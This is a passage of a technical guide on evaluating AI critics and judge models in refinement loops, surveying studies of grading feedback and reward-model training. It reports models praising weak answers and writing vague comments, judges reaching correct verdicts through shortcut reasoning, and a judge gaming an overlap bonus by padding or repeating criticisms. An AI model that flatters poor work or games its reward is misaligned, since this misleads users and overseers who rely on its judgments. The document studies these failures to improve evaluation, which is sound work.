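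The two conditions are easier to test. The slope from the score-guessing test indicates whether feedback is informative about the reward. To test for bias, the evaluator can have the critic comment on the same answer twenty times and count how often its overall judgment contradicts the score. A few contradictions spread over many answers are noise, but if the critic misjudges the same answer most of the time, its feedback will mislead the reviser no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

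## Recognising praise for weak answers and comments that fit any answer

Some of the clearest figures on undeserved praise come from a university course. Zhao and colleagues analysed 3,041 answers by 79 students in Spain to 50 open-ended computer science questions, on subjects such as software testing, databases and web frameworks. The teacher gave each answer a whole-number grade from 0 to 10 and a comment. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite marked the same answers separately. Each model was given the question and the teacher's ideal answer, but not the teacher's grade, and returned four sub-scores, a total out of 10 and a comment.

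The models' totals followed the teacher's grades fairly closely, with correlations of 0.785 for Qwen, 0.813 for DeepSeek and 0.815 for Gemini, and an average gap of 1.2 to 1.6 points. The comments matched the teacher's grades less well, especially on answers the teacher had graded 0, 1 or 2. In the table, a range gives the lowest and highest values among the three models, and tone runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

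| | Teacher, all answers | Models, all answers | Teacher, grades 0–2 | Models, grades 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with praise | 63.7% | 78.1–87.1% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Comments naming a misconception | 15.0% | 4.8–7.4% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Comments with a suggestion | 15.8% | 74.6–92.0% | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Average tone | 0.14 | 0.37–0.40 | −0.07 | 0.17–0.26 |

The models praised the weakest answers at least twice as often as the teacher did. Their handling of misconceptions is more worrying for anyone building a refinement loop. The teacher named a misconception about twice as often in the weakest answers as in answers overall, while the models did so at nearly the same rate in both. They tended to point out missing content instead. For the date function, a model might comment that the code lacks an input check rather than explain that it wrongly treats dates as text. A reviser could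 then add the check and leave the fault in place.

Zhao and colleagues describe the models' tone as uniformly positive regardless of quality, which somewhat overstates their results. On the weakest answers, praise fell from around 80% of the models' comments to around half, and their average tone fell by between 0.11 and 0.23, compared with 0.21 for the teacher. But the models' tone started much warmer and stayed positive, while the teacher's average dropped just below zero. The teacher's tone also rose to 0.45 on the highest-scoring answers, so students could tell a good answer from a bad one by the teacher's tone alone.

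### How far to trust the counts

The team searched for word patterns to find praise, misconceptions and suggestions. "You cover" and "correctly" counted as praise, "confus" and "incorrect" as signs of a misconception, and "improve" and "should" as suggestions. This method can produce obvious mistakes. "You have not correctly explained the test" contains a praise word, and "A container is not a virtual machine" corrects a misconception but contains neither of the listed words. The researchers checked a sample of the results by hand but give no error rate. The patterns could also work better on the teacher's comments than on the models', or the reverse, if the two favour different phrases.

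The tone scores came from VADER, a program that adds up the positive and negative words in a text. Such word lists usually treat "improve" as positive, so a comment that tells a student to improve everything may get a positive score. Most of the models' comments contained suggestions, so this may explain some of their measured warmth. The students wrote in Spanish and VADER's word list is English, so translation may also have shifted the results a little.

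The models' comments were also shorter, averaging 23 to 28 words against the teacher's 59, which left less room to explain a misunderstanding. The models used much of that room for praise and suggestions. DeepSeek's typical comment followed a formula of praise, missing content and a suggestion, which appeared in 83.5%, 88.5% and 92.0% of its comments respectively. These percentages add up to 264, but would add up to at most 200 if no comment contained all three, so at least 64% of the comments must have done so.

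Zhao and colleagues don't report how many answers were in the lowest band. Some of those answers may have been nearly empty, with little to praise or misunderstand. The data come from one course, and two of the three models are cheap, fast versions that were well behind the strongest systems by late 2026. Still, the gap in misconceptions is large enough that faults in the word patterns are unlikely to explain all of it.

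### Whose score the praise contradicts

Praise for an answer that the teacher graded 2 contradicts the teacher's grade, but it may not contradict the model's own score. If the model gave the same answer a 5, its comment and score agree, and both are too generous. Zhao and colleagues grouped the comments by the teacher's grade, not by each model's own total, so their figures don't show how often a model praised an answer it had scored low.

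A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose the teacher's average grade is 6, the grades and the model's scores are equally spread, and the relationship between them is a straight line. An answer that the teacher graded 2 is four points below average. With Qwen's correlation of 0.785 and its average leniency of 1.28 points, its expected score from Qwen is

$$6 + 1.28 - 0.785 \times 4 \approx 4.1 .$$

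An answer worth 4 out of 10 has something right in it, so a compliment from Qwen may fit Qwen's own score. The same calculation gives 2.8 for Gemini and 2.2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek graded 0.55 points more strictly than the teacher on average, yet it praised at least 47% of the answers in the lowest band. Unless it graded weak answers much more generously than answers overall, some of that praise must have contradicted its own score.

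Leniency also varied by subject. On questions about Spring Boot, a framework for building web services, Qwen scored answers an average of 2.27 points higher than the teacher did. Where its comments on these answers were warm, Qwen may have misjudged the answers rather than avoided criticising them.

The two problems need different fixes. If the model has misread the answer, its score and comment are both wrong, so asking it to make them agree won't help. If the score is right but the comment is too kind, the model has judged the answer correctly but failed to express that judgment in its comment. An evaluator can tell the problems apart by reading only the comments on answers that both the target metric and the model scored low.

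An earlier study of the same marking system shows that a low score and a blunt comment can go together. In *JorGPT*, Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues (2025) had models mark C programs by beginners. Five models scored one program between 1.0 and 2.8 out of 10, close to the instructor's grade of 1.3, and none of their summaries praised it beyond acknowledging an attempt. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote, "The exercise has many errors and does not meet the requirements." This is a single chosen example from different models and a different task, so it can't show how common such bluntness is.

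### Comments that don't reveal the critic's own score

*Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (Azurmendi, Arregi and Lopez de Lacalle, 2025) compares feedback with the model's own score more directly. The researchers collected 3,200 essays from an advanced language exam, with official grades from A to E and comments by professional evaluators. They concentrated on grammatical correctness and fine-tuned versions of Latxa, an open Basque language model, to produce a grade, a short comment and examples of errors.

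They measured consistency with a form of the score-guessing test described earlier, using a trained classifier as the reader and comparing its guesses with the actual grades. The measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of comments with actual grade $i$ and guessed grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number that chance would produce. Because the difference is squared, missing by two grades counts four times as much as missing by one. The results below are multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last column gives the share of sentences the model picked out as faulty that human evaluators agreed contained an error.

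| Model | Its grades against the examiners' | Consistency of comment and grade | Picked sentences that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 57.2 | 96.8 | 66.2% |
| Latxa 70B, not fine-tuned | 21.4 | 86.2 | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.9 | 78.5 | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 44.1 | 81.9% |

Every fine-tuned version, including the smaller ones with 8 billion parameters, reached a consistency of at least 94.1. The paper describes the "actual" grade as the human rating in one place and the model's predicted grade in another, but only the model's own grade fits the results. One 8B version had a consistency of 96.1 even though its agreement with the examiners was just 16.7. Its comments could hardly have revealed the examiners' grades so accurately when its own grades were so far off.

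GPT-5's 44.1 could mean that its comments were vague about severity or contradicted its grades, or that the classifier was less accurate on its style of writing. The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of comments as the classifier. Unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, since Latxa scored 86.2 without fine-tuning, after seeing only one example. Asking people to guess grades from GPT-5's comments would help show which explanation is right.

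GPT-5 was also the best of the four at picking out sentences that contained errors. Many of these were spelling or vocabulary errors, which are relatively easy to spot and which scanning the handwritten essays may have introduced. Even so, its low consistency doesn't show that it failed to find faults. A critic can list real errors without making clear whether the essay deserves a B or a D. For revising the essay, such a list may be more useful than a vague comment that matches the grade.

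### When the comment is right and the score is too high

*RealMath-Eval* shows the opposite disagreement. The benchmark contains 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems. Four judge models received the problem, the student's work and a reference solution with marks for each step, and had to reason about the work before scoring it. Even the best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 26.3% of answers. A second person who marked 50 of the answers never differed from the expert by that much.

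Gemini 3 Pro was the judge in the two cases mentioned earlier. In one, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$, and worked on the wrong function from then on. The model labelled this a "Major Error" but gave credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the mistake. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert awarded 2.

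In the other, a student had to show when a sequence is geometric, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The student checked only the first few terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both faults but took off just one mark for the incomplete proof, giving a total of 10 where the expert gave 5. *RealMath-Eval* selected these cases to illustrate large disagreements, so they don't show how often a correct critique comes with an inflated score.

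Judging severity seems to be a common difficulty. Gemini's score differed from the expert's by two points or more on 64 answers, and the researchers attributed 26 of these gaps mainly to disagreement about how heavily to penalise an error. In a refinement loop, a reviser given Gemini's comment on the trigonometry problem could fix the mistake. But a program that keeps the highest-scoring answer, or stops once an answer scores 10 out of 14, might accept the faulty work without revision.

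These rates come from human work, but most refinement loops judge text written by models. On model-written solutions to the same problems, Gemini's score was off by two points or more 12.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% on the students' work. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 43.4% compared with 48.7%.

### Comments that fit any answer

Cisneros-González and colleagues print GPT-4.1's comments on three programs of very different quality, and all three include similar, uninformative advice. GPT-4.1 recommended "improving the clarity of the comments" in an excellent program. It said to "improve some comments and code readability" in a program with a serious error, and to "work on code clarity" in a very poor one. Each summary also contained something more specific, but this advice could fit any of the three programs.

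The program with the serious error multiplied by 12 when it should have multiplied by a number the user entered. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained this in its comment on the program's logic, but its overall summary was "Good job overall but pay more attention to the prompt details." If a system passed only the summary to the reviser, the reviser would not be told about the error, although the critic had found it.

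Extra sub-scores don't necessarily make up for vague comments. In the Spanish course, each model's sub-scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. For Qwen, the reasoning and terminology scores together predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score. A low terminology score is therefore weak evidence that the answer went wrong in its terminology.

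Vagueness also affects reviews of scientific papers. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found model-written reviews unspecific, hard to act on and too positive. It also compares models' comments with points that several human reviewers had raised and that the reviewed papers' authors had accepted and agreed to address. About 13% of the comments from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash matched one of these points, compared with 6.9% from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. A comment can fail this test and still be precise and correct, because a problem that only one reviewer noticed doesn't count. The figures show that models often miss what reviewers consider important, but they don't measure vagueness.

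In the same work, Mun and colleagues took good reviewer comments and spoiled one quality in each, for example by making a specific comment generic or a supportive one harsh. A judge model then had to identify the spoiled quality. It was right more than 94% of the time for every quality except specificity, where its accuracy was 62%. This fits the earlier point that a generic comment is hard to spot on its own.

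In an essay case study from *FeedEval* (2026), only the better feedback on spelling and grammar referred to specific parts of the essay. A writer who revised using the weaker feedback did not address the points that only the better feedback had raised.

### Possible causes, and the evidence for each

Developers commonly train chat models on people's preferences, and if people prefer pleasant replies, a model can learn to be pleasant about bad work. Cisneros-González and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemini 2.0 Flash graded more generously than the instructors, but they also suggest that the model interpreted the grading scale differently, and they tested neither idea. Standards for good feedback can also encourage pleasantness. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier checklist for mathematics feedback in which a positive tone is one of five merits, and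 Mun and colleagues trained their critic to prefer supportive comments. Supportive comments needn't contain praise, but rewarding a critic for warmth at every score does little to make its warmth vary with the score.

The best evidence for this explanation is that models give praise without being asked for it. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, asked seven models from 2024 to assess 35 lesson plans by trainee teachers. The prompt called for an impartial assessment, marks justified by specific references and suggestions for improvement, but didn't mention praise. All seven models praised all 35 plans, and none corrected an error in more than five of them. These exact figures may be unreliable because GPT-4o, one of the seven, did the counting. The study also doesn't separate good plans from bad ones, and every plan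 may have had some merit. It shows that these models habitually give praise, but not that training on preferences caused them to do so.

Models don't always flatter, however. In the statistics exams in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, students with partial or no marks received fewer comments praising them personally and more about the concepts involved. This suggests that the feedback varied with the quality of the answer.

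Undeserved praise may also arise because the critic isn't given the score, as with the date function. The models in the Spanish course weren't given the teacher's grades either, so their comments could match those grades only as well as their own judgment did. Judges' critiques also fit their verdicts better when the verdict comes first, as noted earlier, which supports this explanation. But having the score first doesn't guarantee a comment that reflects it. GPT-5 wrote its grade before its comment in the Basque study and still had the lowest consistency. Order made almost no difference for the fine-tuned 8B models, whose consistency was 94.1 with the grade first and 94.7 with the comment first. None of these studies gave the same critic the same answers with and without the target score, which would be the direct test.

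A third possibility is that the prompt leaves out what the metric rewards. In the Spanish course, the sub-scores measured coverage, reasoning, terminology and transfer, but none measured whether the student had misunderstood something. When a model has an ideal answer to compare against, the easiest comment to write is a list of what the student left out. That would explain why the models mentioned missing content so much more often than misconceptions, but this is conjecture. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether asking for misconceptions would help.

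Adding criteria isn't always enough. The judges in *RealMath-Eval* had the marks for every step and still misjudged how many to deduct for an error. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring it raised the share of answers it mis-scored by two points or more from 28.7% to 34.8%. Even when given two marked examples of the same problem, Gemini and Qwen matched the expert's score exactly less than 40% of the time. Training on many examples did more in the Basque study, where fine-tuning on 2,600 essays raised the 70B model's agreement with examiners from 21.4 to 57.2 and its consistency from 86.2 to 96.8. The rise in consistency may partly come from learning the style that the classifier handles best.

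The remaining possible cause is the template. If a form asks for strengths before weaknesses, the model has to find a strength in every answer, and if it has a space for suggestions, the model has to fill it. The evidence is better for suggestions than for praise. Agostini and Picasso required a list of suggestions, and six of the seven models gave specific advice on every lesson plan. Cisneros-González and colleagues' prompt asked for a sentence on how the exercise was done and where it could be improved, and even the program graded 10 out of 10 received advice on its comments or style. Neither study tested whether the advice disappeared without the request. Praise doesn't seem to need a template, since the lesson-plan prompt had no space for strengths. Forbidding praise in the prompt may remove the compliment without making the model name the fault it left out.

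### Signs to look for in logs

These signs are reasons to read the comments and run the tests described earlier. None of them proves that the feedback is bad.

- Comments praise low-scoring answers nearly as often as high-scoring ones.
- The same advice, such as "improve clarity" or "add examples", appears at every score level.
- Comments on failing answers don't quote or name anything from the answer, such as a line, a variable or a claim.
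- The critic often lists what is missing but rarely explains what is wrong, even when scores are very low.
- A comment contains "major error" or "does not solve the problem" next to a high score.
- A detailed comment names a fault that the summary sent to the reviser leaves out.
- Sub-scores for different qualities almost always rise and fall together.

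## Checking the reasons behind a correct verdict

Suppose a judge compares the faulty date function with a corrected version and picks the corrected one "because its variable names are clearer". The verdict is right, but the corrected version is better because it compares real dates, not because of its variable names. Training can make such judgments more common, because the usual method rewards correct verdicts and ignores the reasons given for them.

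### Rewarding only the final choice

Many generative reward models read a question with two answers, write a critique and then choose the better answer. They are trained on pairs for which people have already made that choice. Under GRPO, the training method mentioned earlier, the model judges the same pair several times, and each judgment earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes that judgment.

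Suppose the model judges the two date functions eight times and chooses correctly four times. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct judgment has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. One of the correct judgments mentions the date comparison, and the other three mention variable names. GRPO applies the same +1 to every word in all four, so the three irrelevant critiques become more likely along with the correct choice.

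Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this is a bigger problem for judging than for mathematics. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one, while a judge with two options is right half the time by guessing. Imagine a judge that sees the real difference in some pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. It wins about as many tosses as it loses, so its lucky guesses equal its errors. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of its correct verdicts that come from luck is

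$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

A judge with 80% accuracy would owe a quarter of its correct verdicts to luck.

Wang and colleagues found rates of roughly this size on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices with written reasons. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. By this standard, critiques were flawed for 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The formula gives 22% for Gemini, which was 82.1% accurate on the dataset, and 24% for Claude, which was 80.4% accurate. Guessing could therefore account for much of the problem, although real errors have other causes too. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may also have been valid ones that the annotator didn't think of.

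Pure guessing mostly adds noise, because a reason that has nothing to do with the choice appears equally often in right and wrong judgments, so its rewards and penalties tend to cancel out. Shortcuts do more lasting damage because training reinforces them. If people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs, "B is more detailed" earns a reward more often than not and becomes more common. Training would favor careful checking if it led to more correct choices, but a small model that checks badly may do no better than the shortcut.

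*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports this kind of drift. The researchers trained one reward model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, and both earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts. They used DeepSeek-R1 to label faults in the models' reasons. Before training, 17.8% of reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts alone raised this to 62.0%, and training on both cut it to 0.05%. The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term more often used for a model that conceals its aims during training. These results show no concealment, and learned shortcuts are enough to explain them.

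### Measuring rationale consistency

The same paper introduces *rationale consistency*, which measures how many of the human reasons a judge also gives. The calculation has five steps.

1. A language model splits the human comments on a pair of answers into single, specific reasons and merges duplicates.
2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every judge must list the same number, such as five, so that a longer list brings no advantage.
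3. A second model scores how well the judge's reasons match the human ones, from 0 for a point that is missing, contradicted or vague to 1 for a full match.
4. The reasons are paired one to one, in whichever way gives the highest total, $S$.
5. Dividing $S$ by the number of human reasons, $H$, gives the result for that pair of answers.

The judge's rationale consistency is the average over all $N$ pairs:

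$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}.$$

In one example, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips" about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The human verdict favoured response B for four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the product name, Tips | 0 | 1 |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | 0 | 0 |
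| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | 0 | 1 |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | 0 | 1 |
| **Share recovered** | **0%** | **75%** |

o3-mini liked B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", but never checked how long A's ads were.

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from getting credit for several human reasons with one broad complaint. Suppose a third judge writes that A "ignores the brief, with no product name and too much text", and adds that A is wordy. The first complaint might match the reasons about the name and the length at 0.75 each, and the second might match the length at 0.25. Counting the first complaint twice would give 1.5/4, or 0.375. Under the rule, the first complaint counts only for the name and the second counts for the length, so the result is (0.75 + 0.25)/4 = 0.25.

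The fourth human reason is a fault in B, the response that people preferred. The measure therefore shows how many of the human points a judge found, but not whether those points together support the judge's verdict. Testing that requires the separate check of critique against verdict described earlier.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

The researchers applied the measure to 19 models on 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. This must be a relative difference, meaning o3-mini scored about half as high as o3, because even the best models reached only around 0.4. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but substantially less consistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 also had lower consistency than GPT-5 and o3, despite similar accuracy.

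The measure seems stable. When Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 each did the matching, their results were almost identical ($R^2$ = 0.983). Models also ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing comparisons by different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). But agreement between two matching models doesn't show that people would match the reasons the same way.

Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tried two ways of reproducing those labels automatically. In one, a model judged each critique directly. In the other, it extracted the main points of the critique and of a human critique and measured their overlap.

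| Checking model | Judging the critique directly | Comparing it with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini's 27% is what we would expect if it accepted almost every critique and most were wrong. With a human critique to compare against, GPT-4o mini did as well as the much more expensive Gemini did without one. The sample is small, but the differences are large. An evaluator may therefore gain more from writing down the main reasons for a few dozen comparisons than from paying for a stronger auditor.

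### Rewarding the reasons as well

If rewarding only the choice encourages bad reasons, the natural remedy is to reward good reasons too. Methods for doing this differ mainly in where they get examples of them.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* takes them directly from people. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k,$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human reason, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge recovers two of them. If they come first in its list, it earns (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5. If they come third and fourth, it earns (1/3 + 2/4)/4 ≈ 0.21. The formula thus favours judges that put the main reasons first.

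The model gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however good its reasons. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model began giving verdicts that didn't match them.

Training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.372, while training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.211. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, the combined reward raised consistency by only 0.014, so most of the improvement didn't carry over. Training on verdicts alone lowered consistency there from 0.239 to 0.168.

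#### Stretching a small supply of human critiques

Wang and colleagues give the judge a reward of 1 for a correct choice, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique overlap enough with those of a human critique. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, predicts the bonus for pairs without one. The team kept updating MetaRM because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

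The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the bonus depended only on how many human points a critique covered, the judge wrote too many criticisms. The team switched to F1, which also penalises criticisms that match no human point, but after long training the judge repeated the same criticism. The instructions for measuring overlap now include a check for repetition.

Across seven benchmarks, the bonus raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

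Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs. A large model turned those critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover, and a smaller model learned from them to write checklists for other pairs. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If the counts are $m$, $u$ and $e$, the critique scores

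$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

If the checklist has four points, a critique that matches three and omits the fourth scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If it gets the fourth wrong instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does.

The checklist also helps when every attempt at judging a pair picks the worse answer. All the rewards are zero in that case, so GRPO gets no training signal. The judge then uses the checklist to revise one attempt, without being told which answer is better. The revision replaces the original only if it picks the better answer.

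Li and colleagues also reran the two earlier methods on their own data. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonus for overlap, with MetaRM | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The earlier methods brought almost no improvement in the rerun. The comparison puts rationale consistency at a disadvantage, because that method could use only the 12,000 pairs that had human reasons. It still nearly matched a judge trained on five times as many pairs, which is a respectable result. The overlap method did not have this disadvantage, so although the rerun comes from a team promoting its own method, it is a reason to doubt that a bonus for overlap reliably improves verdicts.

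#### Finding the differences first

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires the judge to list the differences between two answers before evaluating them. The judge quotes both answers and marks each difference as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, checks each answer against them and chooses one. For the date functions, comparing text rather than dates would be a material difference, and different variable names would be immaterial.

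A large Qwen model wrote the training examples. It drafted the criteria without seeing the full answers, which made it harder to tailor them to the answer it preferred, although the list of differences still contained quotations. The reward multiplies the correctness of the verdict by the share of reference points that the judge's differences and criteria match. It also limits how many of the judge's claims count. Without this limit, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

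The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts reached without matching evidence. RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a judge from content.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct without matching evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
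| Then rewarding verdict and differences | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, as we would expect if the judge had learned to rely on style.

This method doesn't need people to explain their choices, but that is also its weakness. The team kept a training example if its quotations were genuine and its verdict matched the human one. Ordinary training also checks for a correct verdict, and bad reasons can pass that check, so some of the reference differences may be wrong too. The 5.1% partly measures how closely the judge's reasoning resembles Qwen's.

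#### Rewarding agreement

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward without human judgments. The model judges each pair eight times, and its average choice, combined with its decisions from earlier rounds of training, serves as the correct answer. A program then measures how similar the eight critiques are in meaning. Those closest to the rest earn a bonus of 0.1 if their verdict also matches that answer. The team did use human choices to prepare the data, removing pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times.

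With Qwen3-8B, the bonus for similar critiques raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 72.2% to 73.5%. Ordinary training with human choices reached 72.5%. These figures measure verdicts, so they don't show whether the reasons improved.

| Method | Human data it uses | Average accuracy without and with the reward for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 30B | Choices and written reasons for every pair | 80.3 → 84.6 |
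| Wang and colleagues, 7B | Choices for every pair, reasons for some | 61.6 → 63.4 |
| Li and colleagues, 12B | Choices for 60,000 pairs, reasons for 12,000 | 67.4 → 70.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, 8B | Choices only | 78.6 → 81.1 |
| Liang and colleagues, 8B | Choices, only to filter the data | 72.2 → 73.5 |

The benchmarks differ from row to row, so only the change within a row is meaningful. EnGRICH's gain also includes the effect of its guided retries.

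### Objections to these measures

People rarely write down every reason they have. An annotator may stop after finding one decisive fault, and a judge that also finds a second real fault then gets no credit for it, or is penalised if the metric is F1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* includes a case in which three annotators compared two replies to a user who had asked whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers. Their comments yielded three reasons: the first reply made an unsupported claim about a minister, didn't directly deny the hypnosis, and digressed about metaphors. In the comments as printed, the second annotator made two of these points and the third made one, so they would score 0.67 and 0.33 against a list that draws on their own comments. A single case can't establish an average, but it suggests that 0.4 may be closer to what one person would achieve than it sounds.

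A verdict can also have several valid justifications, and the human one may depend on a debatable reading of the task. In the ads example, the user wrote "count limit 100" without specifying characters or words. The annotators counted characters, which makes A's ads too long. If the user meant words, A's four ads total about 65 and are within the limit, and o3 would have earned credit for sharing the annotators' mistake. Low consistency is therefore best treated as a reason to read the critiques. A difference in consistency between two judges on the same comparisons is more informative, because both face the same gaps in the human reasons.

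For ConsistRM, the main risk is that critiques can agree and still be wrong. Suppose seven of eight critiques choose the corrected date function for its clearer names, and one chooses it because it compares real dates. The seven get the bonus because they are similar, and the only useful critique gets nothing. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work that found majority votes can produce a false consensus when a model's outputs are highly correlated. They also tested the opposite rule, giving an extra reward to the least similar critiques, and average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 65.8%. So similarity is some guide to quality on average, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that the model makes consistently.

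The evidence is also partly circular, because a judge rewarded for writing critiques that resemble human ones will score higher on measures of that resemblance. Stronger evidence comes from what happens when someone uses the judge, or from rewarding critics for the revisions they cause, which a later section covers.

### Effects on later training and revision

When a reward model trains another model through its rewards alone, better reasons can help only by improving the verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the trained model scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark when the reward model had learned from both reasons and verdicts, and 62.0% when it had learned from verdicts alone. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

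Wang and colleagues compared two such models. The one whose reward model was trained with human critiques won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four judges. All four favoured it, by 5 to 23 percentage points. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

When Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods, the results were less encouraging. On all three tests, the reward for rationale consistency produced slightly worse models than training on verdicts alone. The overlap bonus produced better models than verdicts alone on two tests and worse on one. EnGRICH did best on all three. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, training with EnGRICH raised the score from 84.8% to 87.1%, while training with the verdict-only reward model lowered it to 83.7%. Chen and colleagues also used their judge to train a model, raising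 its win rate on Arena-Hard from 51.3% to 56.4%. They didn't compare it with a model trained by a verdict-only version of the same judge, so their result doesn't show that better reasons caused the gain.

A judge can also pick the best of several answers. Wang and colleagues tried this on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Without selection, 77.1% of programs passed.

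| Programs to choose from | Judge trained on verdicts only | Judge trained on human critiques too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

More choice made the verdict-only judge worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a faulty program that looks good.

Revising an answer is the most direct test of a critique, because the reviser has to use it. Wang and colleagues took the two answers their judge ranked highest, had each judge critique them, and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a new answer guided only by those critiques.

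| Benchmark | Critiques from the verdict-only judge | Critiques from the judge trained on human critiques |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 67.0% | 68.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 87.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 6.6% | 7.0% |

HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the difference there is eight programs. The gains on the other two benchmarks are small. The HumanEval+ result is still useful evidence, because a program passes or fails on tests, regardless of how closely the critique resembles a human one. However, Gemini is much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter judges, so it may have fixed some faults that the critiques described badly. A weaker reviser might depend more on correct reasons. Li and colleagues also used two smaller revisers, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, on the same three benchmarks, and EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those from the other training methods.

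## How errors in feedback grow over repeated rounds, and how to limit them

In those tests, the reviser used each critique once. A refinement loop uses one critique after another, so a bad comment in the first round can affect every later answer and comment.

### How one wrong comment affects later rounds

Suppose the critic praises the date function for its "simple text comparison". The reviser keeps the comparison, adds a note explaining why it works, and copies it into a second function. The faulty comparison is now in two places, and the note makes it look deliberate. None of this happens if the reviser ignores the praise, and the next section covers evidence that false feedback may do little harm.

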